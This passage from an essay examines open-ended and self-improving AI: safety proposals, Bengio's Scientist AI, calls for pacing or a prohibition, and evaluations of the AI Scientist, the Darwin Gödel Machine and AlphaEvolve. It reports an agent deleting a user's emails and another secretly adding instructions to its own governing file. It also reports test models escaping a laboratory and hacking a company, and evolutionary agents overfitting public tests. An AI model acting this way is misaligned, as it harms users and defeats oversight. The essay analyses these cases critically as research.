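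Making safety a minimum specification gives engineers a target, but it doesn't remove the need to weigh benefits against risks when anyone is unsure whether a system meets it. If safety is a minimum specification, an unsafe system has no benefit to weigh, just as a bridge that collapses under traffic has failed as a bridge. But people deciding whether to switch on a self-improving system won't know whether it is safe. If they think it is 95% likely to be safe, they still have to decide whether a 5% chance of disaster is acceptable.

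Hughes and colleagues also argue that humanity will need open-ended discovery to manage superintelligence. They suggest that, just as societies keep developing norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people, humanity will have to keep finding new solutions to handle a machine that keeps inventing things. Since some failures may be impossible to predict, they want safety measures that adapt to each new failure and get stronger because of it.

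Advocates are probably right that no fixed set of rules would be enough, but that doesn't mean a machine has to invent the new ones. Legislatures and safety researchers already write new rules, and their slowness is a problem mainly because AI is advancing so fast. Much of the need for automated safety research therefore comes from the speed of the technology it is supposed to control. Any approach that relies on learning from failures also requires that people survive them.

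### What Sheth and colleagues would require

The most demanding proposal comes from researchers who are mostly at CISPA, a German centre for information security. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety must come before anyone deploys open-ended agents. They start from Hughes and colleagues' definition and add a measure of harm. Let $h(A_{t'})$ be the harm from whatever the system produces at a later time $t'$, and let $M_t$ stand for what an observer has learned by time $t$. The observer's estimate of the risk is

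$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t].$$

An artifact is acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than some threshold $\epsilon$. A safety certificate fails if one artifact passes and a later one, at time $t^*$, does not:

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

An inspector can approve everything an open-ended system has made so far and still learn little about what it will make next year, so testing has to continue for as long as the system runs.

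The formula understates the danger. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time $t$, so this observer already expects the later artifact to be harmful and could stop the system in time. It would be worse if the observer underestimated the risk of the later artifact because nobody had imagined anything like it, and novelty makes that mistake more likely.

Sheth and colleagues say that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, so they look for early signs in OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after it ran short of working memory and lost an instruction to ask first, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. The same memory failure could have happened to an agent with no open-ended features. In a case that fits their argument better, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions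 to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

They also claim that developers cannot maximize safety, speed and novelty together, and that improving any two must worsen the third. They call this trade-off structural but don't prove it. A better tool for explaining a program's output might improve safety without reducing speed or novelty. Still, the claim reasonably describes current practice. OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. The registry where people share add-ons for it grew to more than 5,400 entries, and a security audit of the registry found 512 vulnerabilities.

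Sheth and colleagues ask several groups to act:

- Policymakers should require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems.
- Companies should build oversight and guardrails, test them rigorously, and evaluate societal and catastrophic risks together with academics, governments and other outside parties.
- Funders should urge researchers to address the risks of their own work and pay for them to do so.
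- The public should have a say in whether the benefits justify the costs.

They are less clear about when this has to happen. The title mentions deployment, and in summarizing the position they write that people must address the risks "before further development". Yet when they answer critics who fear that caution will slow progress, they say they don't want to constrain development broadly. The difference matters a great deal for self-improving AI, because a company might use such a system only to improve the system itself and never deploy it to customers. A rule about deployment would then come too late to prevent an accident inside the laboratory.

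### Whether the condition changes what anyone does

A condition on the benefits changes behaviour only if some result would make researchers stop. That requires a test that a system can fail and somebody with the authority to act on the failure. Ecoffet and colleagues offer neither, which is understandable in a short paper about open questions. Hughes and colleagues describe what a good system would be like and recommend pursuing safety and open-endedness together, because the right safety measures may depend on how the system works. That is sensible engineering advice, but it also lets people keep building while the condition is unmet. Sheth and colleagues come closest to meeting these requirements by proposing audits and outside evaluators, but they give no value for the threshold $\epsilon$, and they are asking other people to submit to the audits.

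In practice, researchers have mostly just stated this condition at the start of their papers. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which Stanley and Clune co-wrote, begins by saying that more powerful AI would bring tremendous gains, provided that people can solve the real and significant challenges of AI safety and existential risk. The condition didn't affect the experiments, which train agents in three simulated worlds and measure how many tasks they learn. Leaving it out of the experiments is defensible, because an agent that gathers wood in a two-dimensional game can't hurt anyone.

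The case for control first ought to affect Recursive, since Clune co-wrote the 2020 paper and his co-founder Rocktäschel co-wrote the 2024 one. Rocktäschel previously led research on open-endedness and self-improvement at Google DeepMind, according to NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*. In 2024 he and his co-authors wanted systems that human observers could follow well enough to direct. Recursive aims to build AI that keeps improving itself without any human involvement, according to The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The two aims could be compatible if people set the limits and the system explains itself as it goes, but they would be very hard to combine if the system worked much faster than anyone could read its explanations.

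Clune's work on finding other models' failures suggests that the condition has influenced which research topics these authors take up. There is no sign yet that it has led any of them to give up a capability they could have built, but the founders have probably not yet faced that choice. The results that Recursive has published so far are modest, and nobody has argued that they are catastrophically dangerous.

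### An AI that explains and does not act

Many people outside the field reject the choice between taking the risk and giving up the cures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, and his colleagues think AI could speed up science without being an agent, meaning a system that plans and acts in pursuit of goals. Their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), proposes a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world and leave people to act in it.

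The system would have two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities attached. The inference machine doesn't pick a favourite theory. It averages over all of them according to how well the data support each one. If $D$ is the data, $x$ a question, $y$ a possible answer and $\theta$ a theory, then

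$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid D)\, P(y \mid x, \theta).$$

Suppose the data give a 70% probability to one theory of a disease and 30% to a rival. If a drug would work with probability 0.8 under the favoured theory and 0.1 under its rival, the overall probability that it works is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. The same probabilities help scientists design experiments. Because the theories disagree sharply about this drug, scientists could learn which theory is better by testing it. They would learn little from testing a drug on which both theories agreed. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can suggest useful experiments in this way without having goals of its own.

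Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to keep an AI system from developing goals. Developers would set the training objective so that it doesn't depend on the system's effects in the real world. They could also ask the system to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist, so that it can't make its own forecasts come true. The researchers expect more computing power to make such a system safer, because its training has one correct solution and more computation brings it closer. They cite evidence that current models, by contrast, become more deceptive with more training.

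Bengio and colleagues would use the system to help scientists in fields such as healthcare. They would also use it to check the actions that other AI agents propose and block those too likely to cause harm. Although they object to reaching superintelligence through agents that nobody knows how to control, they hope the system could later help people build it more safely.

Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should carefully evaluate severe risks of unknown likelihood before taking them. Critics usually object that caution also harms people, for example by delaying cures. The proposed Scientist AI would supply many of those cures, which partly answers the objection, but only if the system works.

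Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper is a research plan, however, with much left to prove. No computer can consider every theory, so the real system would use neural networks to approximate the calculation, and the guarantees would be only as good as the approximation. A careless user could also easily turn the system into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve something, carrying out the answer and automatically repeating the process. And a system that can work out how to cure diseases can probably work out how to cause them, whether or not it has goals. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of the system to block answers that break ethical guidelines, but anyone who stole the system could remove that safeguard.

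A Scientist AI would provide only the benefits that AI-GAs share with other routes. Anyone who mainly values the benefits specific to the AI-GA route still has a reason to want AI-GAs, but that reason doesn't justify hurrying.

### Tool AI and the call for a prohibition

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, makes a broader case for what he calls tool AI. He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and that developers could leave out at least one of these and still build extremely useful systems. Tools in this sense include a program that is superb at designing proteins but can do nothing else, and a Scientist AI, which would cover every subject but wouldn't act by itself.

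In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". In the announcement, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organizers say that AI tools could bring a "pro-human AI renaissance" and help solve the most pressing problems. They reject the idea that opposing superintelligence means opposing cures.

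More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon as signatories. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that Bengio signed too.

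The statement and Hughes and colleagues' specification both make the benefits conditional on safety. The statement would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence until there is evidence that it is safe, whereas the specification lets researchers build and look for that evidence as they go. The statement also gives the public a veto, which directly addresses the problem that Recursive's investors would take the profits while everybody shared the danger. Its weakness is that a consensus has no obvious threshold. If 80% of experts judged a design safe, supporters of the ban could reasonably disagree about whether to lift it, and patients would have to wait for the benefits in the meantime.

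### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies building the most advanced AI made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that their industry believes it may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company.

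The signatories asked for the ability to slow automated research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but despite Gold's headline, they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They disagree about when to use that ability. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the governance tools won't become excessive.

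The signatories accept that automated research could bring a dramatically better future. They want time to make it safe and don't propose another route to the benefits, which puts them nearer to Ecoffet and colleagues than to Aguirre. Their letter bears on Clune's claim that self-improving AI is inevitable. They say that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down and that the means to slow down together don't yet exist. If governments created those means, the technology might still be inevitable, but they could delay it, leaving a few extra years to test the alternatives.

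Signing the letter may have required little sacrifice. Many of the signatories could immediately put less effort into automating AI research, but the letter doesn't commit them to doing so. Still, their continued work isn't good evidence of insincerity, because a person who sincerely believes that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful competitor would also keep working.

### The reply that tools won't be enough

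Advocates of open-ended AI doubt that tools can do the hardest work. Hughes and colleagues note that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, keeps finding new strategies through self-play, but only for Go. Self-play of this kind can't by itself discover science that requires combining insights from distant fields. Sakana AI says its systems must stop being "static tools" and become autonomous researchers, because evolution innovates by building on its own past discoveries.

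This objection is a good one against very narrow programs, but it is much weaker against a Scientist AI, which would be as general as its designers could make it. A system can know about many fields without having goals, and it needs only the broad knowledge to connect a finding in immunology with one in chemistry.

Hughes and colleagues make another argument that does apply, which is that discovery is a process of experience. Somebody makes a guess, tests it against the world and uses the result to make the next guess. A model that studies a fixed collection of data can't do this. But people could carry out the experiments a Scientist AI suggested and give it the results, so the laboratory as a whole would go through the same cycle. This would be slower than a fully automatic laboratory, perhaps much slower. The advocates can fairly count the lost years against the safer route, though they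 would also have to show that their own route is safe enough to justify taking it instead.

### Stepping stones

Stanley and Lehman, who invented novelty search, have a deeper objection to any programme that sets out to cure a particular disease. They argue that the steps leading to an ambitious goal usually don't resemble the goal, so a search that measures progress by closeness to the goal will discard those steps and keep others that look promising but lead nowhere. They think it is better to collect interesting things in many directions and notice when one of them makes something new possible. If they are right, a well-behaved tool that answers our questions would be of limited help, because we would be asking the wrong questions.

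There is some historical and experimental support for taking an indirect route. Ecoffet and colleagues mention neural networks, whose potential was unclear to AI researchers for many years and which now underlie nearly everything in the field. A funder in those years who paid only for the most promising route to intelligent machines could easily have rejected them. Hughes and colleagues report that POET's robots, which can move between obstacle courses, eventually mastered some courses that robots trained directly on them could not.

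A list of lucky accidents from history doesn't show how often undirected research does better than planned research, because we remember the odd projects that led to something and forget the thousands that didn't. Planned research has had great successes too, including AlphaFold, which DeepMind trained solely to predict the shapes of proteins.

Zhang and colleagues found that undirected exploration alone achieves very little. They gave agents a large pool of tasks in two simple game worlds, Crafter and BabyAI, and compared three ways of choosing what to practise next. The first chose tasks at random. The second chose tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. The third did the same but asked a language model which tasks people would find interesting, and almost never chose the others. An agent counted as having learned a task once it succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table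 gives medians over ten runs.

| How the agent chose tasks | Crafter: interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | BabyAI: tasks learned, out of 1,364 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and interest | 14 | 8 |

In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues added two kinds of task to the 15 interesting ones: 90 dull tasks, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, and so on up to ten, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. A filter for dull tasks was bound to help there, although it also helped when they made the tasks dull in other ways. None of the three methods trained towards one distant goal, so the experiment doesn't test Stanley and Lehman's main claim. It does show that an undirected search needs a good way to judge which tasks are interesting, and in this case that judgment came from human writing. Zhang and colleagues say they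 didn't write a formula for interest because programs tend to exploit such formulas by producing endless trivial variations that score well.

Even if Stanley and Lehman are right, their argument supports free and varied research, which people can do with good tools. Thousands of scientists with different hunches could each ask a Scientist AI their own questions. The argument supports autonomous machines only if humans are too slow or too unimaginative to find the stepping stones themselves. That may be true, but the history of science can't show it, because humans found all the stepping stones in that history.

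The argument is also hard to reconcile with what the companies promise. According to NDTV, Socher expects that once self-improving AI exists, humanity will mainly have to decide how to allocate computing power, for example by choosing which disease to cure first. Choosing a disease and directing a machine at it is the kind of planning that Stanley and Lehman say doesn't work for ambitious goals. Socher could answer that the open-ended phase produces a very capable researcher, which people then give ordinary goals. That is coherent, but open-endedness would then be needed only to build the researcher, and a Scientist AI might do the researcher's job instead.

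An open-ended search that finds things no planner would have looked for may also find a weapon that no inspector was looking for, because the stepping stones to a disaster are as hard to foresee as those to a cure. Clune and his co-authors described this problem in 2020.

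## Whether open-ended systems have sped up science

Advocates of open-ended search promise that it will speed up science, and they have now built enough systems for others to check that claim. For each result, we need to ask whether it is a real advance in knowledge and whether open-ended search produced it. If a language model solves a problem at the first attempt, the result may be very useful, but it is not a reason to accept the extra dangers of an open-ended process.

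Three systems have received the most attention. The AI Scientist writes research papers, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, and AlphaEvolve improves algorithms and mathematical constructions. A computer can score what AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine produce, but nobody has an equally reliable way to score research papers automatically. The AI Scientist has done much worse than the other two.

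### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI released the AI Scientist in 2024 and announced the "beginning of a new era in scientific discovery". The program was supposed to carry out a whole machine learning study, from the first idea to the finished paper and its review. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* by asking it to find ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products.

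They had assumed that they could type in a question and get research back. Instead they first had to write a template, which contained the goal, working code for an experiment, code for the charts and two seed ideas. The program then went through four steps:

- It generated ten more ideas with a language model.
- It searched a database of papers for each idea, and labelled the idea novel if it found no clear match.
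- It used a coding assistant to alter the experiment in the template, up to five times per idea, and ran the result.
- It wrote a paper about each experiment that ran, and then a review of the paper.

The novelty check passed all twelve ideas, although several were well known. One of these was a seed idea that published papers had already described under the same name. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. One that ran was meant to compare four settings but used only the first. Of the seven resulting papers, four contained wrong or invented numbers. In one paper, the program called an algorithm energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had gone up.

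The program's own reviewer rejected all seven papers, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because it also rejected nine out of ten papers by humans, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted.

Beel and colleagues compare the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were nonetheless impressed that each paper took only about $6 in fees and 3.5 hours of human work, and they regard the failures as technical hurdles that later versions will probably overcome. Their test was also small, with a single dataset, and used a language model from May 2024.

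The second version of Sakana AI's system, from 2025, needs no code template and explores experiments as a branching tree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that three papers written by the system went through blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold but was not published, by prior agreement.

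This was a clear improvement on papers with invented numbers, but passing peer review is weak evidence of a discovery. NeurIPS, another large conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can exploit this by submitting many papers. If a mediocre paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, someone who submits three of them has a 49% chance of getting at least one in. Sakana AI disclosed how many papers it had submitted, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that other developers could report only their acceptances.

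Neither test shows what open-ended search contributed. Beel and colleagues tested the whole program without removing any part, so their results don't show whether searching through many ideas did better than asking the same language model for one. The workshop result has the same limitation.

### Six days with an unpublished question

Kirgis and his co-authors wanted a harder test than blind review. They found two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, gave an AI agent the central research question of each, and asked the original authors to grade its work. The agent couldn't look up the answers on the web, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

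The agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credits for the language model, further credits for experiments, and full web access. It did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The logs show how the agents failed. They proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, but tested them on small handmade or synthetic datasets and then presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and they finished with hours left and less than half of the model budget spent. Other AI programs reviewed the drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

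The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers is a very small sample. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and different supporting software, nearly all the same failures recurred. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Any conclusion about what agents can't do may soon be out of date.

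The agents gave up too early and didn't return to promising alternatives. An advocate of open-endedness could find some encouragement in this, because open-ended algorithms keep an archive of earlier attempts so that a search can return to them. But the agents also couldn't tell whether a result was good enough to publish, and an archive doesn't help with that. A language model's judgment of what was interesting was good enough in OMNI's game worlds, but here the AI reviewers could only recognize that the papers were bad.

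### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The second system, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem of judgment by working only on tasks with an automatic score. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for a realistic AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. Clune is a co-author of the paper, and several of the other co-authors worked at Sakana AI.

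The program starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. It then repeats the following steps:

- It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
- The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at test problems and proposes one new feature for itself.
- The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
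- The child takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code, however low its score.

The choice of parent is the open-ended part. Suppose agent $i$ solves a fraction $\alpha_i$ of the test problems and already has $n_i$ working children. Its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

and its chance of becoming the next parent is this weight divided by the sum of everyone's weights. An agent that solves 50% of the problems and has no children has a weight of 0.5. An agent that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so the search is about ten times less likely to pick it. But once the better agent has four working children, its weight falls to 0.1, only about twice that of the weaker one. The search keeps going back to agents it has neglected, in case a mediocre one leads somewhere.

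The system is less open-ended than its name suggests, because its goal never changes. Zhang and colleagues mention as future work a version whose tasks also evolve, "as in true open-ended processes". The system also cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, which people wrote. It improves only the software around the language model and does not retrain the model.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

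After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real Python software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing a few lines of a file and for replacing a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They had also begun to try each problem several times and choose the best attempt.

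These are useful features, but a competent software engineer could have suggested any of them. The best human-designed open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced solved 51.0% of the same 200 problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore roughly matched what engineers had already built in open source, and it fell short of the best commercial agents. Doing this automatically was impressive, and it may become important if the method keeps improving, but it didn't give software engineers new abilities.

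Most of the gain on SWE-bench seems to be real. When Zhang and her co-authors ran a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the evolved software, it solved 59.5% of the problems, compared with 19.0% in the original software. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, higher than the original agent.

The results from the agent that evolved on Polyglot, using OpenAI's o3-mini, are much less convincing. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced o3-mini, the evolved software solved 33.3% of the problems and the original software 32.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 36.8% and 35.6%. These gains of just over one point suggest that most of the improvements worked around weaknesses of o3-mini, though Zhang and colleagues present them as a sign that the improvements generalize across models.

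### How much of the gain belongs to open-endedness

The best direct evidence on the value of open-ended search in AI research comes from Zhang and colleagues' ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed. The table shows each version's best score on the tested parts of the two benchmarks, and its gain over the first agent's scores of 20.0% and 14.0%.

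| Version | SWE-bench | Gain | Polyglot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 30.0 | 38.0% | 24.0 |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 19.7 | 30.0% | 16.0 |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 19.0 | 28.0% | 14.0 |
| No archive, always changes the latest agent | 23.0% | 3.0 | 14.0% | 0.0 |

The SWE-bench results may overstate how much open-endedness helps, because the version without an archive is a very weak baseline. Removing the archive cuts the gain from 30 points to 3, so the archive appears to account for 90% of it. But the version without an archive always builds on its latest working version, even if the latest change made it worse, whereas any sensible engineer would undo a bad change.

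The version that always picks the best agent is a fairer comparison. It can discard a bad change, as ordinary goal-driven search does, but it never gives a mediocre agent a chance while a better one exists. The share of the gain that comes from giving such agents a chance is

$$\frac{50.0-39.7}{50.0-20.0}=\frac{10.3}{30.0}\approx 34\%.$$

On Polyglot the same calculation gives 8 points out of 24, or 33%. If one accepts the numbers, open-ended exploration contributed about a third of the improvement. Letting the agents improve the system that makes the improvements contributed a similar amount, 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. One can't simply add these shares, because the two parts work together. A better agent makes better changes, and the archive keeps that agent available to make them.

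The path to the best agent on SWE-bench supports the same conclusion. In rounds 4 and 56, an ancestor of this agent scored lower than its parent, but the search continued from there and found an agent better than any before it. Stanley and Lehman's claim about stepping stones usually rests on historical examples. This search is recorded in full, although its goal is far more modest than curing a disease.

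The estimate of a third is still uncertain. The Polyglot difference of 8 points is four problems out of 50. Zhang and her co-authors ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they give only one score for each weakened version. Picking the best of many agents on a small test also inflates the scores, because the top agent is partly lucky. The best agent scored 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 38.0% on the smaller test, which cuts the gain from 24 points to 16.5. The weakened versions' scores might have dropped by less or more on the full benchmark.

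The full system also cost more, at roughly $22,000 for a run of about two weeks on SWE-bench, compared with $10,000 for the version without an archive or the version in which the first agent makes all the changes. That is about $730 per percentage point gained for the full system and $530 when the first agent makes all the changes. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls, and the cheaper version did level off quickly. But they don't report what the cheaper version would have achieved with another $12,000, perhaps from a fresh start.

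### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Other researchers took up the idea quickly. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys 31 works from 2025 and 2026 on self-improving agents and the software around them. One of these, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, extends the original argument about stepping stones. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is, while the Darwin Gödel Machine uses the agent's own score.

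The most ambitious successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes from some of the same researchers, working mostly at Meta. They wanted to get around a limitation of the original, which improves at improving itself only because both the test and the self-modification involve coding. An agent that evolved to write better poetry would not get better at editing its own code. They therefore combined the part that solves problems and the part that makes changes into one program that can edit both.

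It did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot and also improved at predicting which research papers reviewers would accept and at designing rewards for robots. Versions without self-improvement or without open-ended exploration made little or no progress.

One experiment addresses whether a program can learn to improve things in general. The researchers took agents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and had them grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The agents were still good at producing better agents for this new task, and nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes changes. Besides learning how to do particular tasks, they had apparently learned something about how to improve a program, such as keeping a memory and tracking performance.

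This is better evidence for recursive self-improvement than the original experiment provided. But Zhang and colleagues say that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The language model stays the same throughout, and such systems can't improve forever by finding better ways to use it. People also choose the tasks and the tests, and in the main experiments they fix the rule for choosing parents.

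The Decoder noted that Recursive, which wants to go much further, had published no technical results when it launched in May 2026. The improvements in training and chip code that Socher has described are also scored automatically.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, has the best claim of the three to have discovered something new. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes what happens next as a loop that mimics natural selection. The system keeps a population of programs, a language model alters some of the better ones, and the evaluator scores the results.

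Only the top-ranked programs that work go back into the population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system can keep the population diverse by dividing it into separate islands or by preserving good programs of different lengths and levels of complexity. Maintaining diversity is the main idea in the system that comes from open-endedness research.

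Circle packing is a typical problem. The aim is to fit a given number of circles into a square without overlap, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. Each program outputs a list of positions and radii. The evaluator checks for overlaps and adds up the radii, so nobody needs to trust the language model.

AlphaEvolve has improved several mathematical bounds in this way. On one problem, about how concentrated a function and its frequencies can be at the same time, it lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists practical uses: scheduling work in data centres, speeding up matrix multiplication, designing circuits and improving the code that compilers generate. These are real advances, though many are small. Even a small engineering improvement can matter a great deal, because tiny savings add up when a company runs the same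 calculation all day.

People do much of the work, however. Experts spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). AlphaEvolve also isn't open-ended in the full sense, because it works toward a single goal set by its user and generates varied solutions only to reach a higher score.

### Whether evolution beats asking repeatedly

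AlphaEvolve's success might come from evolution, or from a good language model, a good evaluator and many attempts. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's open version of the same idea, and compared it with two much simpler methods.

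The first method, independent sampling, prompts a language model for a solution many times and keeps the best. The second, sequential sampling, prompts the model for a batch of programs, then includes a random selection of those that ran in the prompt for the next batch. New programs can build on earlier ones, but the selection doesn't favour those with the best scores. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem. The table shows four of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for comparison.

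| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

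Across the nine problems, sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and AlphaEvolve on four. Independent sampling, which has no memory, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. Building on earlier programs helped a little. Sequential sampling did better than independent sampling on four problems, worse on two and the same on three.

These results count against the claim that elaborate evolution is what matters. Their source is surprising, since Sebastian Risi works at Sakana AI and Yonatan Gideoni did part of the research as an intern there. But they don't settle the question, because the experiment included only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, and AlphaEvolve, which probably had a far larger budget, did much better on the problem with the spheres. Evolution may matter most on the hardest problems, where a few hundred attempts make no progress.

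Reformulating the problem helped far more than changing the search method. When the researchers reformulated the uncertainty problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's on the original version. Human experts choose these formulations. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that current systems have only a "confined form of open-endedness", since they can't alter the parts of a problem that matter most. An advocate can take this as a reason to build more open-ended systems, but it is also a good reason to think that people deserve much of the credit for the existing results.

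People also influence the search through what they tell the model. Sakana AI advertises how few attempts ShinkaEvolve needs, but the system's default instructions for circle packing include expert hints, such as where to put the larger circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in three runs out of three with those hints, but in only one with minimal instructions.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. This open evolutionary system outperformed ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions and equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the design of an evolutionary system can affect its performance. However, these comparisons are only between evolutionary systems, so they don't show that any of them needed evolution.

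### What the programs change

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents, including ShinkaEvolve, on mathematical and programming problems. Each run had 100 rounds, and the researchers classified every change the language models made.

The models most often adjusted a number already in the program. Structural changes were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run.

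They also built on their earlier results less than the comparison with evolution suggests. In the typical run, the best program was only six steps from the starting program on mathematical problems, and four on programming problems. Most of the remaining rounds went into dead ends. Stanley and Lehman would expect many of these, so they don't by themselves count against open-ended search. But four or six steps is a very short chain for a method whose supposed strength is that discoveries accumulate.

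Some of the progress on programming problems was also illusory. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the solutions on tests the search had never used, and found that two of the four systems had fitted their solutions too closely to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. Another system gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

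This weakness is especially worrying when the method is extended to science. Searching for a mathematical bound is safe because the evaluator measures exactly what the user wants. In most of science, the available score comes from a substitute, such as a simulation or a small experiment, and a strong search will find any flaws in it.

### Research at the large laboratories

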